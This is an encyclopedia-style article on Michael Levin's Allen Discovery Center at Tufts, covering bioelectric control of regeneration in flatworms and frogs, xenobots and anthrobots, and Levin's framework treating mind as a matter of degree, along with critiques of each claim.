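# The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts: Michael Levin's research on diverse intelligence and the debate over AI minds

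## Cell voltage, body shape and the founding of the center (1995 to 2022)

The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, in Massachusetts, studies morphogenesis, the process by which cells build the shape of a body or organ. The biologist Michael Levin has directed it since its founding in 2016. Its early experiments examined cell voltages in flatworms and frogs. These experiments led Levin to argue that memory and problem-solving occur in living tissue without brains. He later argued that mind is a matter of degree and can also occur in machines, which brought his developmental biology laboratory into debates over whether AI systems have minds.

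### Founding and funding

Levin, born in Moscow in 1969, studied computer science and biology at Tufts and took a doctorate in genetics at Harvard. In 1995 he and his colleagues there published work tracing the differences between an embryo's left and right sides to genes that are active on only one side of the early chick embryo. The journal *Nature* later counted the work among the past century's milestones in developmental biology. Levin opened his own laboratory at the Forsyth Institute in 2000 and moved it to Tufts in 2009.

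Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, funded the center. His bioscience fund, the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group (2016), announced $10 million over four years, with the potential for $20 million over eight. BioCentury's *Paul Allen to invest $100M in biotech* (2016) also reported that the group intended a second four-year term at the same rate. *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences*, from the university's news service Tufts Now, gave a maximum of $30 million, which does not match the other two accounts.

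Allen was never the only funder. Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) also lists the Mathers Foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the National Science Foundation as funders of the center's 2017 flatworm experiments. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has paid for work on frog embryos. The eight years foreseen in 2016 ended in 2024. Levin and his colleagues still published under the center's name in 2026, but it remains unclear whether Allen money still funds their work.

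### How cells hold a voltage and share it

Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Pumps in the membrane move ions, which are charged atoms, from one side to the other, so that potassium is concentrated inside the cell and sodium outside. Ion channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane, let particular ions leak back. When mostly potassium channels are open, potassium flows out and takes positive charge with it. The inside becomes negative, until the electrical pull inward balances the outward push of the concentration difference. For a single kind of ion, the Nernst equation gives the voltage at which this happens:

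E = (RT / zF) × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, z the charge of the ion and F the Faraday constant. With typical mammalian values for potassium, 5 millimoles per liter outside and 140 inside, E is about −89 millivolts. A real membrane leaks several kinds of ion, and its voltage settles between their balance points, so opening or closing channels shifts the voltage. Biologists call a cell depolarized when its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarized when its inside becomes more negative.

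Nerve cells switch between these states within milliseconds. Other tissues change state slowly, and according to *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review of memory in flatworms, these slow changes help regulate whether cells divide, specialize, migrate or die. In this literature, bioelectricity means all signaling by voltage and ion flow, in every kind of cell.

Gap junctions are channels that join neighboring cells into a network and let ions and small molecules pass between them. As charge spreads through them, neighboring voltages even out, and the tissue forms regions that each have roughly one voltage. Some channels also open or close in response to voltage, which creates feedback, because a depolarized region can hold open the channels that keep it depolarized. The same cells, with the same genes, can then settle into either of two lasting states. In Tufts University's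 *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page about his laboratory, Levin compares this with computer memory. BETSE, a simulator that Alexis Pietak built with Levin, computes the ion flows cell by cell to predict which voltage patterns a sheet of tissue can hold.

Levin also claims that such patterns store a target morphology, the body shape towards which cells grow or repair and at which they stop. Nobody has found a literal image of the body stored in a worm, but experimenters can test whether briefly disturbing the voltage pattern, without changing the animal's genes, alters the shape it builds after its next injury, and whether the alteration lasts. Levin describes three ways a pattern might specify a shape. It can be a map, with voltage differences laid out where the organs will form. It can also correspond to an organ without resembling it, or simply trigger cells to build whatever belongs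 in that place.

### Worms that keep regrowing two heads

Planaria are freshwater flatworms that regrow whatever is cut off. A middle piece grows a head at its front wound and a tail at its rear one. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues tried to change that result permanently. They cut the heads and tails off worms from a clonal strain of *Dugesia japonica* and, within half an hour, put the middle pieces into water containing octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. After three days they moved the pieces to plain spring water, where octanol washes out of the tissue in about a day.

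Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 pieces had a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and an irregular shape. The team then cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, and all 100 grew two heads again. The pattern persisted through repeated cuts over months.

When the team cut 155 of the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, 23% surprisingly grew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size did not do. Most researchers would have counted these normal-looking worms as unaffected by the drug. The rate was similar, at 24.5%, among 439 such worms given a second dose of octanol.

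So these worms had changed in a way nobody could see. The researchers first checked markers for brain and head tissue, an early head gene, a tail gene and the distribution of dividing stem cells, and found them all much the same as in untreated worms. But the voltage pattern was different. A dye that brightens in depolarized cells showed one depolarized region in untreated worms, at the head. In the treated worms that later grew two heads, it showed a second one near the tail.

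To find out whether this mattered, the team recut 102 two-headed worms and soaked them in SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarizes planarian tissue by blocking an ion pump. Of these, 34% returned to one head and stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls, soaked in the solvent alone, stayed two-headed. In the normal-looking worms, the same drug reduced the share that grew two heads to 1%.

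That reversal is the main evidence for an electrical cause. Gap junctions pass small molecules as well as ions, so octanol alone cannot separate an electrical cause from a chemical one, but SCH-28080 acts on voltage by another route and had the opposite effect. The evidence against a hidden difference is weaker. Some marker comparisons used only five worms, and Durant and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered head gene could still differ. Their dye also reaches only the outermost 50 micrometers of the animal. "Unchanged genes" means that the genome was not edited. Gene activity does change, because a second head requires head genes to switch on at the tail end, and the team expects voltage to act upstream of them.

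Critics have questioned how rare two-headed worms are, but in response to a different experiment, in which Levin's group sent 15 middle pieces into space and got back one worm with two heads. Sluys and Stocchino (2017), in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, replied that such worms also arise spontaneously in laboratory stocks. Levin's group answered in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, citing many thousands of its own control animals over 17 years and noting that most of the critics' cases concern other species. One worm is weak evidence for either side. The octanol result is much safer, since the spontaneous rate would have to be enormous to account for two heads in a quarter of nearly 600 pieces.

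In another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, some animals treated with octanol regrew heads shaped like those of three other species. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* also reports matching changes in brain shape and in the distribution of stem cells.

Daniel Lobo, working with Levin, used computer models to study how planaria regenerate. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, a century of experiments with cuts, drugs and silenced genes had never produced a single model that explained the results. Lobo and Levin wrote an algorithm that evolves candidate regulatory networks, simulates published experiments on each, and keeps the networks whose simulated worms come closest to the real ones. In 2015 it found a network that reproduced the main head-and-tail results. Lobo defends the method in *A dynamic architecture of life*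 by arguing that feedback makes these systems too complex to work out by inspection.

### Scrambled faces

In 2009 researchers in Levin's laboratory left a camera running overnight on early frog embryos. According to *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, McCormick's profile of Levin in LIFE magazine, the processed images showed voltage differences in the shape of the face that was yet to form. Levin named the pattern the "electric face", and it is his best example of a map.

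A pattern that appears before a face forms could be a cause of the face or a by-product. In 2012 Levin and two collaborators interfered with the process by disrupting a proton pump in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. The resulting "Picasso tadpoles" had misshapen and misplaced eyes, jaws and other parts. The team measured 32 points on each face and followed the animals for several months.

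The displaced parts of the face moved by unusual distances and in unusual directions, both front to back and side to side, until most of the faces were close to normal. If facial development were a fixed series of movements, each part would have moved its usual distance and finished as far out of place as it started. The correction began before metamorphosis, the change from tadpole to frog, and did not depend on thyroid hormone, which drives that change, so ordinary remodeling does not explain it.

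Only some kinds of defect disappeared. A 2025 follow-up, *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, examines those that persist. The earlier work had not explained how a tadpole's tissue detects that a part is out of place or what triggers the repair, and the follow-up starts from those two questions. The 2012 experiment is also weaker evidence about the role of voltage than about the correction itself, because disrupting a proton pump also alters acidity and gene activity, and tracking 32 points shows where the parts went but not what guided them.

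### A leg after one day of treatment

An adult clawed frog that loses a hind leg grows a spike of cartilage in its place. In 2022 a team from Tufts and Harvard's Wyss Institute, led by Nirosha Murugan and including Levin and the engineer David Kaplan, reported a way to regrow much more of the leg. In the universities' announcement, *Achieving a milestone, scientists regrow frog's lost leg*, Silver calls the result a functional, nearly complete limb.

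After the amputation, the researchers fitted a wearable cap, the BioDome, over the stump. A silk gel inside it delivered five compounds: BDNF, which supports nerve growth; growth hormone; retinoic acid; resolvin D5, which calms inflammation; and 1,4-DPCA, which limits scarring. They removed the cap after 24 hours and watched the frogs for 18 months. One comparison group had no treatment and another wore the cap without the drugs. Freethink's *"BioDome" triggers near-complete limb regeneration in frogs* reports that the empty cap gave slightly more growth than no treatment, and that only the frogs that received the drugs regrew nearly complete legs. These frogs also recovered movement and sensation.

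In *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states*, Russell, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed tissue from 18 frogs in that experiment, nine treated and nine without the cap. At the stump, treatment had lowered the activity of genes linked to scarring. In the brain, 29 genes differed in activity between the two groups after a day and 32 after a week, but most of the response to losing a leg was common to both groups. There were only three animals per group at each time point, and none of the sampled frogs had worn an empty cap, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the drugs from those of the device.

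The experiment is good evidence that a short signal can start a long building process whose details the experimenter never specifies. It is much less direct evidence that the signal is voltage, because none of the five compounds is a drug aimed at ion channels. An earlier tadpole experiment provides more direct evidence. Levin's group changed the voltage at the wound and obtained legs with working muscles, touch-sensitive nerves, toes and toenails. The voltage was, in Levin's terms, a trigger, and *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure*, in Physics Today, points out that it contained no information about any of those parts.

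### Eyes, brains, tumors and trained worms

Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* describes most of the following results from the same program. The group induced working eyes in places where tadpoles have none, including the tail, by setting a particular voltage in a patch of tissue. In tadpoles with severe brain defects, restoring the voltage pattern led to normal brains. The group also produced tumors in frogs by imposing an abnormal voltage on healthy tissue. In 2016, it prevented tumors or reversed existing ones by using light to control electrical signaling, as Tufts Now reported.

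Levin trained planaria to cross a rough surface for liver, cut off their heads, and waited two weeks for new ones to grow. The regrown worms went to the food sooner than worms trained in smooth dishes. Some record of the experience must have survived outside the brain, or in whatever shaped the new one. Levin suspects that bioelectric states store the memory, but he writes on his laboratory's page that "we don't know yet" where it is stored.

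### What has reached mammals and patients

All of these results come from worms and frogs. Levin said in an IAI TV interview, *Michael Levin*, that the bioelectric methods are not in use in human patients. He and Kaplan founded a company, Morphoceuticals, to develop the limb work for clinical use, and Tufts University's *Setting the Regenerative Process in Motion* gives studies in mammals as the first step. The researchers had begun testing the treatment in mice by the time of the frog announcement, and they expected mammals to be much harder, since a frog at least regrows something after it loses a leg.

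In 2026, Ling Yu, Ken Muneoka and colleagues got further with mice, without manipulating voltage. Their paper in *Nature Communications* describes giving adult mice two growth factors, FGF2 and then BMP2, at the site of an amputated digit. The digit grew back with bone, joint, ligaments and tendons, without added stem cells, as Rozenbaum explains in *Unlocking the power of limb regeneration with mouse models* (2026). This supports Levin's view that adult mammals keep a dormant capacity to rebuild, and shows that chemical signals can activate it. Diabetic Foot Online's *From scar to salamander* (2026) lists the obstacles to using this approach in patients: delivery, dose, timing, and the risk of cancer when adult cells behave like embryonic ones.

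### How much voltage explains

Biologists have long accepted that voltage takes part in development, but they dispute its role. They call a signal permissive if a process merely needs it to run, and instructive if it determines which of several things gets built. Levin holds that voltage is instructive, and reviewed the case in *Endogenous bioelectrical networks store non genetic patterning information during development and regeneration*.

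His best argument is that the group reports getting the same anatomical effect through different channels and ions, as long as the cells reach the right voltage. Sodium, potassium and chloride have different chemical side effects, so if the outcome follows the voltage whichever ion carries it, voltage is the more likely cause. A result in planarian worms also supports a role for voltage. Silencing the gene for beta-catenin, part of the Wnt pathway that sets the head-to-tail axis, gives the worms extra heads, but hyperpolarizing the tissue suppresses those heads even while the gene is silenced.

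However, manipulating beta-catenin also produces extra heads, without anyone touching an ion channel. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports the same effect from drugs that act on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine. Voltage is therefore one of several ways to influence the same machinery. Durant and colleagues reply that existing Wnt models do not explain why two-headedness lasts through many cuts, why identical worms differ, or how a drug that changes voltage can reset them, though they too expect other mechanisms to take part.

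The philosopher Wiktor Rorot raises a more general worry in *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026). He argues that research of this kind relies on a shortcut, assigning a function (here, handling information) to one structure (here, the electrical activity of cells). The shortcut is useful, but it can fail in known ways. It can hide the structure's other functions and the contribution of parts that never vary in the experiment and so never show up as causes. Rorot does credit the planarian work with direct intervention, which he finds lacking in comparable claims about plants.

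Levin's standard reply to skeptics addresses a different objection, that it is all just chemistry. He agrees that there is always a physical explanation. But he argues that describing programming as pressing keys would miss everything that lets a programmer get results, and his group knew which channels to target only because it was tracking the voltage pattern. This is a fair defense of voltage as a useful level of description, but it does not answer Rorot's question of what else is at work at that level. Only experiments that vary the chemical and mechanical conditions along with the voltage could settle that.

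The Levin Lab presents its voltage research as a complement to work on genes and biochemical signals, a more modest claim than critics sometimes suppose. In the center's theoretical paper *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) write that tissues correct their shape "probably using biochemical, mechanical and bioelectrical cues". The role of voltage may also differ from organ to organ. In a regrowing leg, voltage seems to switch on a program whose details are specified elsewhere, while in the face its layout matches the anatomy. Levin says that how tissue reads either kind of pattern is still poorly understood.

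## Living constructs from frog and human cells (2020 to 2026)

The worm and tadpole experiments changed signals inside animals whose normal shape was known. From 2020, Levin's laboratory and computer scientists at the University of Vermont took cells out of frog embryos to see what the cells would do without the rest of the body. They made biobots, small moving constructs of living cells, and named the first ones xenobots after the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*. Nautilus (2022) lists the team's core members as Levin, the biologist Douglas Blackiston, the computer scientist Josh Bongard and the roboticist Sam Kriegman.

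### Bodies designed by computer

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to design bodies for a goal, such as moving as far as possible in ten seconds. The algorithm built the bodies from two kinds of simulated block, one representing passive skin and the other contracting heart muscle. It started with random bodies, then repeatedly scored each one in a physics simulator and replaced the worst with randomly altered copies of the better ones. The team ran the whole process 100 times and kept the best body from each run.

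Many of these designs would have failed in a real dish, so the team kept only those that still moved well when the timing of their muscle contractions was scrambled. It also rejected designs that were more than half muscle or had notches narrower than about 100 micrometers, which living tissue closes up. To build a design, the researchers placed future heart tissue between two pieces of future skin, let the layers heal together, and carved the result by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire.

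The first simulations produced bodies that spent almost half of each stride in the air, while the real constructs never left the floor of the dish. Adding water drag and randomizing the muscle timing brought the simulations closer to what the tissue could do.

For the main test, the team built six copies of one design and suppressed their cilia, the beating hair-like projections on skin cells, so that only muscle could move them. Over 27 ten-minute runs, the upright xenobots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They traveled much less far when turned upside down, also as predicted. This is good evidence that the designed shape caused the movement, though only for one design. Real xenobots also swept loose particles into piles and closed cuts in their own tissue. Only simulated xenobots carried an object in a pouch.

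### Spheres that swim

*A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) presented xenobots that form on their own, without carving. A piece of tissue that would have become skin, cut from the top of an early frog embryo, closes into a ball. Within days the ball grows cilia and starts to swim. It lives for about 10 to 14 days on the yolk stored in its cells.

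The team also gave these xenobots a molecular memory, using a protein that changes when light of a particular wavelength strikes it, so that an observer can later tell whether a xenobot was exposed to that light. This engineered record is not evidence that the cells themselves remember anything, as Levin suspects the cells of his trained flatworms do.

### Copies made from loose cells

Swimming xenobots push particles into heaps. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) tested what would happen if the particles were living cells. They left 12 spherical xenobots overnight in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. The moving spheres pushed some of the cells together, and these cells stuck to each other. Over five days, any pile of at least about 50 cells could turn into a new swimming sphere. The researchers then moved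 the largest of these offspring by hand into a new dish with fresh cells.

This is kinematic self-replication, in which a machine copies itself by moving and assembling parts it finds around it, without growing or dividing. Some molecules replicate this way, but biologists had never seen a whole organism do it. The crucial control was a dish of loose cells without parents, where no offspring formed at any cell density tested.

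In four of five trials the spheres produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth, where the cells were densest, they produced two. Each generation had fewer and smaller spheres than the one before, until the piles of cells were too small to develop.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a parent shape that would keep the process going longer. It found a C shape, which collects cells in its opening. Researchers carved C-shaped parents and ran three trials, which produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the trial that reached two. The average rose from 1.2 generations to 3, which was statistically significant but based on eight trials in all.

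The C shape lasted only one generation, because the offspring of C-shaped parents were ordinary spheres. These spheres were larger than the offspring of spherical parents, and across the trials larger first offspring were associated with more generations. So the algorithm improved the founders' ability to make big piles, but the benefit faded in later generations.

### Swimming spheres of human airway cells

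Xenobots were made from embryonic frog cells, and it was unclear whether other cells could do such things. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) showed that adult human airway cells could, by growing them into anthrobots. In the lung, these cells line the passages and their cilia sweep mucus along. Over two weeks in a gel, a single cell multiplies into a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside, where they cannot move the ball. The researchers dissolved the gel, moved the balls into liquid in non-stick dishes, and regularly added retinoic acid. Within about a week, the tissue had turned its ciliated side outward and many of the balls began to swim.

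Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 micrometers across and swim at 5 to 50 micrometers per second. They usually survive for 45 to 60 days, according to the Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells*. The team followed 2,281 of them for three weeks. About half never moved, although most of those had cilia. A drug that blocks the beating of cilia sharply reduced movement in the rest.

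An anthrobot's shape largely predicts how it moves. Most that swam in straight lines had cilia all over, while most that swam in circles had cilia concentrated on one side. None of the anthrobots that Gumuskaya and colleagues saw traveling were of the smallest and roundest type. The team suggests that cilia spread evenly over a small sphere push in all directions, so their forces cancel out.

In the best-known anthrobot experiment, the team grew a flat layer of human neurons in a dish, scratched a gap in it and added anthrobots. The anthrobots moved across the scratch, and the neurons closed the gap where the anthrobots were. This surprised the researchers because airway cells have no known role in repairing nerves. The anthrobots might release substances that help neurons grow, or simply give them something to grow across, so the result does not show that anthrobots detect damage or try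 to heal it. Telling these explanations apart requires repeating the test with an inert object of the same size, and separately with airway tissue that does not move.

### Sound, chemical traces and neurons

Levin's group next asked whether cells change their gene activity once they are free of the embryo. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, compared spherical xenobots with frog embryos of the same age. After excluding genes known to be active in embryonic skin, they found at least 537 that were more active in xenobots. Some of these belong to a group linked to the perception of sound and mechanical stimulation, which prompted an experiment.

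The researchers vibrated a dish at 300 hertz and filmed seven xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after. The xenobots had been swimming in tight circles. During the vibration they moved faster and in straighter paths, and afterwards they went back to circling. Young xenobots without cilia did not move, so the vibration was not simply shaking them about. Embryos of the same age, which glide on cilia, did not change their movement.

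The control embryos also have muscles at that age, so the team treated them with tricaine, an anesthetic that blocks sensory-motor responses. This weakens the control, because the drug may have suppressed the response the team was looking for. The result shows that vibration changes how xenobots swim, but not that they sense it in a way that embryos cannot.

In the 2026 preprint *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, researchers briefly exposed xenobots to an extract of frog embryo cells or to ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy and signaling. Each exposure changed how the xenobots swam but not how their cilia beat, and left its own lasting pattern in gene activity and calcium signals (Cowing, 2026). This is memory in a broad sense, since the cells' later state depends on which chemical they were exposed to. Memory in the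 everyday sense would also require the xenobots to use that trace, for example by responding differently the next time they encountered the same chemical.

In the same year, *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) described xenobots with neurons. The researchers placed clumps of future nerve cells inside xenobots before the tissue closed, and the clumps grew into branching, active neurons. The resulting "neurobots" followed more complex paths than ordinary xenobots and were idle less often. But xenobots implanted with cells that had not become neurons also moved in somewhat more complex ways, though that increase was not statistically significant. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not follow more complex paths than those with less. Fotowat and colleagues accept that something other than nerve signals explains at least part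 of the difference between neurobots and ordinary xenobots. Neurobots also had fewer ciliated cells for their size, which could change how they swim.

### The argument from missing evolutionary history

Biologists usually explain an animal's abilities by the survival of its ancestors. Frogs can jump because frogs that jumped well left more offspring. Xenobots have no xenobot ancestors, so Levin infers that selection for being a good xenobot cannot explain why they swim, heal or build copies. In Popular Science's *Meet xenobots, tiny machines made out of living parts*, he says of replication that "we didn't program that in" and credits the "native problem-solving capacity of cells". In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, the builders ask what evolution learned in making the frog genome if the same cells can also form xenobots. They answer that it learned more than how to make a frog, since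 it produced cells that form flat skin when their neighbors make them do so and a swimming creature when left alone.

The argument applies only to the xenobots that form by themselves, because the 2020 designs were selected in computer simulations for moving well.

The obvious reply is that the cells have ancestors even if the xenobots do not. Natural selection gave frog embryos the skin cilia they use to glide, and it gave their cells the tendency to stick together and close wounds. A ball of these cells will swim even though there was no selection for swimming balls. Similarly, human hands can play the piano although they did not evolve to do so.

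The team's own simulations support this reply. The simulator used to design the C shape contained sticky blocks, bodies pushed by randomly directed forces, and a minimum size for a viable pile. Nothing in it sensed, remembered or pursued a goal, yet its bodies replicated, and it correctly predicted that C-shaped parents would replicate better. If cilia, stickiness and shape are enough to predict that improvement, there is little reason to credit the parents with solving a problem. Engineers elsewhere work from the same assumption. *AggreBots*, for example, describes assembling ciliated tissue in modules to control how a biobot moves.

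The gene results are harder to explain by cilia and stickiness, because nobody could have predicted from those two facts which genes would become more active. But the results may reflect an older evolutionary history. Pai and colleagues found that the genes more active in xenobots tend to be ancient and shared with distantly related animals, and suggest that the cells draw on systems from their distant evolutionary past. If so, the xenobot's way of life may be less new than it seems. However, the study's method dates only genes, so it cannot show that any ancestor lived like a xenobot.

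Levin's inference therefore holds in the narrow sense that selection never acted on xenobots as whole bodies. But selection on their cells, together with physics, can explain most of their observed behavior. Levin thinks that selection gave the cells a general ability to cope with new situations, and he has since looked for a further source of such abilities in what he calls Platonic space, a non-physical realm of patterns. Better evidence for a general ability would be a biobot that reached its usual result by another route when the normal one was blocked, as the displaced parts of the tadpole faces did. Xenobot replication has not shown this, since it stops when the piles of cells come out too small.

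### "Living robots" that "reproduce"

In 2020, Popular Science's *These tiny living robots could help science eavesdrop on cellular gossip* told readers not to worry about "Frankenfrog invasions", partly because xenobots could not reproduce. Less than two years later, the team announced that xenobots could reproduce. The Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* (2021) said that new xenobots go out and build copies of themselves "again and again", but the longest run in the experiments was four generations. Other outlets went further, including Dezeen in *Living robots evolve to procreate in "astounding" scientific breakthrough*.

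Nothing in the experiment evolved in the biological sense. Evolution needs offspring that inherit differences from their parents, but these offspring do not inherit the C shape and contain none of their parents' cells. Their cells come from a pool taken from about 30 other embryos. This is also the best objection to the word "replication", since the parents only push the loose cells together and the cells do the rest. One reader in an online discussion, *AI-Designed "Xenobots" Can Reproduce*, asked whether loose frog cells would do the same if left together. They did not in the dish without parents, so the push matters.

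The builders respond that they never claimed ordinary reproduction. They use "kinematic" for the kind of replication the mathematician John von Neumann described, in which a machine assembles copies of itself from parts around it. But von Neumann's machine also carried a blueprint of itself and a device for copying that blueprint. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledge that xenobots have no clear counterpart to either.

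The word "robot" is open to a similar objection. Biologists have studied the same frog tissue for decades under the name "animal cap". Gumuskaya and colleagues note that three other laboratories had recently made ciliated airway spheres much like anthrobots, but treated them as organoids, small tissue models for studying the lung. In remarks that Smithsonian reprinted, Bongard replied that a robot is defined less by its material than by what it does, "which is act on its own on behalf of people". He added that a xenobot is clearly an organism too. In *Biological Robots*, the builders say their formal term is "reconfigurable organisms".

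By Bongard's definition, the name reasonably fits the 2020 xenobots, because people chose a task and designed bodies to perform it. It is less apt for a sphere that forms by itself and swims in circles, at least until someone finds a use for it. The builders intend to find uses. Bongard and Levin founded the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms, a joint venture of their universities, and Fauna Systems, a company in the same field.

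Safety was the most immediate ethical question. In 2020 Bongard said, as quoted by BioEdge, that xenobots are biodegradable and after seven days are "just dead skin cells". Replication adds little risk in the present versions, because it requires loose frog stem cells in clean salt water, which ponds do not provide, and a person to move each generation to a new dish.

In their 2020 paper, Kriegman and colleagues presented xenobots' short lifespan as a safety feature, but they also imagined xenobots with reproductive systems that could clean up toxic waste on a large scale. A construct that could sustain itself outdoors would need a different safety argument. Neurobots also raise the question of whether a construct with working neurons could feel anything, which can't be settled by limiting its lifespan or keeping it in a sealed dish.

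## Mind as a matter of degree: the framework and its tests (2019 to 2026)

Tadpole faces that correct themselves and flatworms that keep regrowing two heads seem to pursue a goal. Since 2019 Levin has argued that "goal" means the same thing for a patch of tissue as for a dog or a person, and that the three differ only in degree. Most biologists would call a tissue's "goal" a figure of speech.

Levin drew on basal cognition, the study of memory, learning and problem-solving in cells and other systems without brains. Slime molds, for example, learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach food. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin quote Pamela Lyon, a leading researcher in the field, who defines cognition as whatever lets an organism become familiar with its surroundings, value them and deal with them so as to survive, grow and reproduce. Levin places his work in the wider field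 of diverse intelligence, which includes machines and hybrids, so he needed a measure that also fits things that do not grow or reproduce.

### The size of a goal

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off until the two match. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin treated such loops as the simplest case of having a goal, which a system can have without knowing it. He proposed comparing systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goal they can pursue. He called this the cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can influence one another. The cone encloses everything the system can remember, anticipate, measure and try to change.

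Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, apply the idea to a bacterium, a group of salamander cells and a person. The bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it over micrometers and minutes. The salamander's cells are individually almost as limited, but together they rebuild a lost limb and stop when it is complete. No single cell can measure the length of a limb, so Pezzulo and Levin assign the goal of rebuilding it to the group. A person can buy sugar for a cake, or work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond the person's own life.

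Levin also applies the cone to cancer. In his account, a cell whose gap junctions close loses contact with the network that maintains the organ, and its goals shrink to its own survival and division. He inferred that cutting electrical communication between cells should cause tumors and that restoring it should suppress them, and he cites his group's frog experiments as confirmation.

The cone is hard to measure. Levin called it "semi-quantitative", and Pezzulo and Levin now give it further dimensions, such as the complexity of a goal and the variety of means for reaching it. These dimensions need not increase together. A honeybee, for example, may navigate over a large area but plan only a short time ahead. Area alone is not an adequate measure, because a power grid that holds its frequency steady across a continent would then outrank a dog. But without a rule for weighing the dimensions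 against one another, researchers can use the cone to describe two systems but not to determine which has more mind.

### Finding the tool that works

In 2020 Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in Aeon, "Cognition all the way down". Dennett had long argued for the "intentional stance", treating a system as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps predict its behavior. The essay extended this approach down to single cells. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, Dennett and Levin reject the view that humans have real goals while everything else has "only metaphorical 'as if' goals". SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) points out that they did not claim that cells are conscious.

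Levin turned this outlook into a method in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME, 2022). It ranks systems by "persuadability", the kind of tool that changes their behavior most efficiently. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts. Anyone can change what a thermostat does by resetting its target, without knowing how it works inside. A dog learns from rewards, and a person may respond to a good argument. The further along this scale a system lies, the less the experimenter needs to know about its mechanism.

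The experimenter has to find a system's place by trying the tools and comparing how much prediction and control each one provides with the effort and knowledge it requires. The system's material does not settle the matter, nor does whether it evolved or was manufactured. The best tool also depends on the task. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin advises choosing an orthopedic surgeon who thinks the body works as a mechanical machine and a psychotherapist who does not.

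Levin's main argument for a continuum comes from embryos. Every person began as a single egg cell, and embryologists have found no step in development at which a mind suddenly appears. This makes a sharp boundary hard to defend, but it does not prove that the egg has a small amount of mind, because a gradual process can still produce an abrupt change, as when slowly heated water reaches its boiling point.

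TAME also implies that a failed test proves little about a system, although a successful one sets a minimum for its intelligence. Levin treats a system's place on the scale as an empirical question, but adds that any estimate of its intelligence depends partly on the observer's limitations. If an experimenter fails to train a system, the system may be incapable of learning, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong reward.

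### Finding a way through a space of states

In 2022 Levin and the researcher Chris Fields proposed that cognition in any system is skill in navigating a space of states, the set of all conditions the system could be in. For a walking animal the states are places, for a cell they may be patterns of gene activity, and for a growing body they are possible anatomies. Fields and Levin adopt William James's idea of intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means.

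Newt kidney tubules, for example, can reach their normal anatomy through different mechanisms. Eight to ten cells normally form the wall around each tubule. When researchers enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells build a tubule of the usual size. If the cells are very large, a single one bends around itself to leave the same central channel.

Several collaborations extended the framework. Levin and the neuroscientist Karl Friston modeled morphogenesis as a kind of inference, in which cells act to make the signals they receive match those they expect. Pezzulo and Levin proposed explaining regeneration by starting from the target shape instead of the molecules. Erik Hoel contributed mathematical tools for testing whether a coarse description of a system can be more informative than a detailed one. Bongard and Levin argued that different observers can usefully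 interpret the same physical events as different computations. Levin also argues that competent cells change evolution because, by correcting the effects of bad genes, they make natural selection less likely to remove those genes and more likely to favor better correction. In 2024 he proposed treating memories as agents that adapt to a changing body. One of his examples is moths that retain what they learned as caterpillars.

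In 2025 Chis-Ciure and Levin tried to put a number on skill in navigation:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the average cost for the system under study. If K is 0, the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold gain in efficiency. The random searcher must have the same goal, possible moves and cost per move as the system.

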